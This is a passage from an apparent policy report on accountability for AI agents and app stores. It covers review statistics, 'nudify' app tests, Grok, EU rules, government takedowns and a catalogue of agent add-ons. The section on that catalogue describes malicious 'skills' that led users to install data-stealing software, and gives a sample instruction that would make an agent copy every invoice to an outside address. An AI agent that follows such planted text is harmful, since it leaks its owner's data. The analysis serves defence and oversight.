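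The signature system also covers only some of the conversations that agents have. American rules define a voice service as one that connects to the public telephone network and uses ordinary phone numbers, so the system doesn't cover calls between WhatsApp users or chat messages. A scammer with a cloned voice can therefore move to an app, although the app's operator may have its own record of the account. Two agents negotiating a timber price don't need to use the phone at all.

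Traceback may be a better model for agents than attestation. Suppose a joinery's agent hires another agent, which hires several more, and one of those hires a haulier. The haulier could ask who hired it, and an investigator could repeat the question at each link until reaching the joinery. This would not require a central record of everyone's transactions. Phone companies answer such questions because they have contracts with the companies they connect to, keep records and can lose access to the network if they refuse. An agent that exists for 20 seconds has none of these reasons to answer, so the duty would have to fall on the company that runs it.

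## App-store review of AI software

The joinery's owner got her agent from an app store, which had examined the program before she could download it. Like phone companies, banks and card networks, Apple and Google check people and firms, but they also examine the software.

### From submission to removal

If the publisher of the joinery's app submitted it to Apple or Google, it would go through roughly six steps.

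1. *Identify the developer.* The publisher opens a developer account. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require it to give truthful, current information about itself and its business.
2. *Submit the app.* The publisher uploads the program and describes its features. Apple also asks for a working demo account and a live connection to any servers the app needs.
3. *Scan it.* Software looks for malware and other known problems. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.
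4. *Try it.* Human reviewers compare the app with the store's rules on matters such as safety, privacy and payments. AI tools point them to suspicious patterns.
5. *Decide.* The store approves or rejects the app. The publisher can fix a fault and resubmit, or appeal.
6. *Check again.* The store can remove the app later and close the publisher's account.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's yearly summary give the latest totals. The 2024 figures are from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and heise online's *Google*.

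| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions Apple reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Submissions Apple rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apps Apple removed after approval | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apps Google blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |

Google also banned more than 80,000 developer accounts in 2025, but its summary gives no total for apps removed after publication.

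These figures are weak evidence about safety. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover faults such as crashes and missing features, about nine times as often as its safety rules. Removals doubled partly because Apple cleared out 72,271 outdated apps. Google credits prevention for the fall in blocked apps, but the number would also fall if its reviewers missed more apps that break the rules.

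### A fixed program and a changing model

App-store review mainly checks software before release, whereas a bank monitoring payments checks conduct as it happens. Checking before release works well for a calculator, which will work the same way next year. The joinery's app mostly displays a chat window and passes the owner's requests to a model on an AI company's server. The publisher could switch models, rewrite the agent's standing instructions or connect the agent to a phone service overnight, all without changing the approved program on the owner's phone.

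Even if nothing changed, a short trial would rarely expose an occasional mistake. Suppose the agent gets one order in 1,000 badly wrong and a reviewer places 20 test orders. The chance of seeing at least one bad order is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

Apple deals with this mainly by holding the publisher responsible, and its guidelines extend that responsibility to chatbots that run outside the submitted program. In October 2026 it added rule 2.5.19, which restates its ban on misrepresenting an app to reviewers and then changing it, for instance by adding features they never saw. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that it removed nearly 59,000 apps for such "bait-and-switch" changes in 2025. But an agent can become more capable without any new feature. If the AI company releases a model that is better at negotiating discounts with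 suppliers, the publisher may not have changed anything that Apple's rule covers.

An operating system is better placed than app-store review to limit what an agent does in use. On Macs, a permission called Full Disk Access can expose a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history to an app. Apple announced tighter controls on this permission in a developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, citing AI agents' growing abilities as one reason. Such limits apply whichever model the agent uses, but they are crude, because an agent allowed to read a business's invoices can still misread them.

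### Rules on data, generated content and new code

Apple's App Store privacy rules have named AI since November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). An app must disclose that it shares personal data with "third-party AI" and get the user's explicit permission first. Reviewers enforce this. *iOS App Review*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, quotes a notice rejecting an app because it didn't explain what data it sent, name the recipient or ask permission. The rule suits store review because a reviewer can see whether the app asks for consent, though the reviewer can't see what the AI company later does with the data.

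Apple requires apps with chatbots to filter objectionable material, let users report it and block abusive users. In October 2026 it told developers to prevent and remove sexual images of real people made without their consent, including AI-generated ones. According to 9to5Mac, Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke.

An older Apple rule, guideline 2.5.2, conflicts with agents that write software. It forbids apps from downloading or running code that changes their own features or those of other apps. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relays a report that Apple used this rule to hold back updates to Replit and Vibecode, which turn plain-language descriptions into working software. Apple was reportedly close to approving both after their developers agreed that Replit would open the apps it generated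 in an outside browser and Vibecode would stop making software for Apple devices. Apple said it had no rule specifically against such tools.

The security reason for the rule is sound, because Apple can't review code that an app will generate after approval. Moving the generated code to a browser keeps it separate from the approved app, but nobody reviews it there either.

AI coding tools have also given reviewers more to do. OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes an 84% surge in submissions and delays of up to 30 days. Apple says its review has "seamlessly scaled". Submissions to Apple rose by only 18% in 2025, but the surge may have come later. Adding a consent screen to the reviewers' checklist creates little extra work, but testing how an agent behaves over hundreds of tasks, and repeating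 the test whenever its model changes, would create far more.

### A search for apps that undress people

The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the American nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, tested the stores three times in 2026 by looking for apps that undress people in photos. This is a fair test of app review because both stores explicitly ban such apps and a tester can quickly check whether an app breaks the ban.

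The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes the largest test, published in October. The researchers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one Apple account and one Google account. They searched for 14 terms, from "nudify" to "AI photo editor", and tried the first 15 apps from each search. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked the apps to undress the women or swap their faces onto naked bodies.

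Both stores blocked the most obvious searches, such as "nudify" and "deepnude". The boy's accounts could still reach 135 apps that could produce such images, whether or not parental controls were on. Many of the apps were rated suitable for teenagers because both stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings. Both stores also advertised undressing apps to the boy's accounts.

The table compares the three tests. The January figures are from Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) and People of Color in Tech (2026). The April figures are from Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple's April response is from Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026).

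| Test | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Stores' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 at Google, 47 at Apple | 705 million | $117 million | Apple removed 28; Google removed or suspended several |
| April | About 38 | 483 million | $122 million | Apple removed 15 and contacted the developers of six |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Google suspended apps and restricted search terms; Apple rewrote its rules |

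The download and revenue figures cover all uses of an app, so they include people who paid for a photo editor to brighten holiday pictures. October's broader search terms probably brought in popular general-purpose editors, so the increase in revenue from $122 million to $3.9 billion in six months doesn't mean that revenue from undressing features grew 32-fold.

The tests also can't show what share of undressing apps the reviewers stop, since outsiders don't know how many developers tried to list one. They do show that complaints can identify apps that reviewers missed. In all of 2025, Apple cited its rule against pornography for only 360 removals, although it may have removed some undressing apps under other rules. A single search by a small nonprofit then led Apple to remove 28 apps.

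Removing an app from a store also has limited effect, because apps that Apple and Google had removed kept working on the researchers' phones. Stopping them would require disabling the installed copies or shutting down the servers that make the images.

Some publishers disguise their apps to get through review. Gangwar describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like harmless tools but revealed a deepfake generator after installation. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

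App stores take a share of what apps earn, which weakens the stores' incentive to review them carefully. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The letters accused the companies of processing payments for illegal images and threatened civil penalties under Californian law, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps.

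Apple issued its October rules on AI nudification three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked the company to comment on the latest findings. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) discusses the rules alongside a year of similar controversies. The timing suggests that publicity influenced Apple, though the company may already have been drafting the rules.

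### Grok and X

In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until X fixed the problem.

X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Both apps stayed in the stores. The threat of removal may have contributed to X's changes, but regulators in several countries were pressuring X at the same time, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

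Removing 28 small apps while keeping Grok is hard to explain by any principle. One possible defence is that Grok and X have many more lawful uses than an undressing app. But some of the apps in the October test were also general editors, and removing X would have angered millions of customers.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Like the Act's other prohibitions, the ban is aimed at those who supply or use the systems. It does not appear to give app stores a separate duty to test every photo-editing app.

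Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a store that learns of an illegal app and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. The Act also requires the largest platforms, including both of these stores, to assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content. The ban therefore strengthens complaints to a store, because a banned app breaks the law as well as the store's rules. Finding the apps will probably still depend on groups like the Tech Transparency Project.

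### Catalogues of add-ons for agents

Stores for AI agent add-ons have begun to appear. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer. Users extend it with "skills", packages of written instructions and sometimes code, which they can download from a public catalogue called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could publish a skill there.

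Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills in the ClawHub catalogue in February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to install another program, which stole passwords and other data. ClawHub has since added automated malware scans.

Apple and Google don't publish a comparable rate, but 12% is evidence of what happens when almost nobody checks submissions. A basic identity check might have made a campaign of 335 skills harder to run. Skills are harder to scan than ordinary apps because they can do harm through plain English. A sentence telling the joinery's agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address contains no virus for a scanner to find, and in another skill the same sentence might be a legitimate request from the firm's accountant.

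### Websites and direct installation

A publisher whose app fails review can offer the service on a website instead. Apple recommends this in its guidelines to developers whose apps don't suit the store: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." A service that makes fake nudes from photos works as well in a browser as in an app, although its seller then has to find a payment company willing to serve it. Many agents don't need a store because they run on servers or office computers.

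Android users can also install apps directly from websites or other stores. Google's built-in scanner checks these apps too, and in 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious ones from outside Google Play. The scanner looks for harm to the phone's owner, such as fraud or data theft, so it might pass an app that harms someone else, like an undressing app.

Google is extending identity checks to developers who don't use its store. Under the timetable it announced in 2025, certified Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would start requiring apps to come from verified developers in September 2026, and other countries would follow from 2027. Google argues that a "real, accountable identity behind every app" stops offenders from returning under new names. It has promised lighter checks for students and hobbyists who distribute to a limited number of devices, and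 a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after warnings. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, still objected that the plan would make independent distribution depend on Google's approval.

By contrast, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Apple to let people install iPhone apps from other stores and from developers' websites. Apple still puts these apps through a narrower review called notarisation. Apple's February 2026 guidelines required notarised apps to follow the rules on running new code, sharing data with AI services and identifying the developer, but not the rule against pornography. Apple added in October that it would also keep apps that facilitate child exploitation out of these other channels.

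The two policies can coexist, because the Digital Markets Act allows proportionate measures to protect a device. Knowing who made an app is also a smaller intrusion than deciding what it may contain. The conflict is over who controls verification, because if Google can withdraw a developer's verification, it can make that developer's apps hard to install from any source, including a rival store. An independent body could check identities instead, which would keep most of the benefit for investigators.

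### Government pressure

App stores are convenient for governments because one request can remove an app from sale throughout a country. Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to government demands in 2025, each only in the country that demanded it. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 12 in 2023, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

These totals leave out removals made under less formal pressure. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it, although no court had ordered the removal. Apple said law enforcement had informed it of safety risks. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the app put agents in danger, while its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to apps that warn drivers of speed traps and later sued federal officials. Apple's transparency report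 for 2025 does not include ICEBlock among its 39 American takedowns, all of which were apps from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that Apple withdrew temporarily to comply with a statute.

ICEBlock wasn't an AI product, but a government could likewise ask app stores to remove a chatbot that criticised it. Requiring app stores to screen AI apps for danger would make such requests easier to disguise as safety measures.

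### Judging rivals' AI products

Apple also reviews products that compete with its own. Replit and Vibecode are alternatives to Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Replit partly blamed the blocked updates for its fall from first to third among free developer tools. Engadget's *Apple may open up the App Store to agentic AI* points out that people who can generate their own apps may buy fewer from Apple's store. Apple's security argument and its commercial interest led to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

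Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that they had conspired to favour ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Musk had said that no AI company except OpenAI could reach first place there, but the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had done so that January.

The conflict of interest will grow as Apple sells an agent of its own. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) reported in May that Apple was looking for a way to admit other companies' agents. In the autumn, Apple began letting any developer test connections to Siri AI, its new assistant, which can place orders and make bookings through other companies' apps. Developers define in advance which actions Siri may take in their apps. This would be easier to review than an agent with open-ended powers, because a reviewer can inspect a list of actions. It would also put Apple's assistant between the joinery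 and its suppliers' apps, while Apple decides which competing agents may do the same job.

A developer who thinks Apple has treated it unfairly has to appeal to Apple. In 2025 Apple received 26,305 appeals against removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appeals concerned fraud or illegality. That may be true, but no outside body reviews the decisions.
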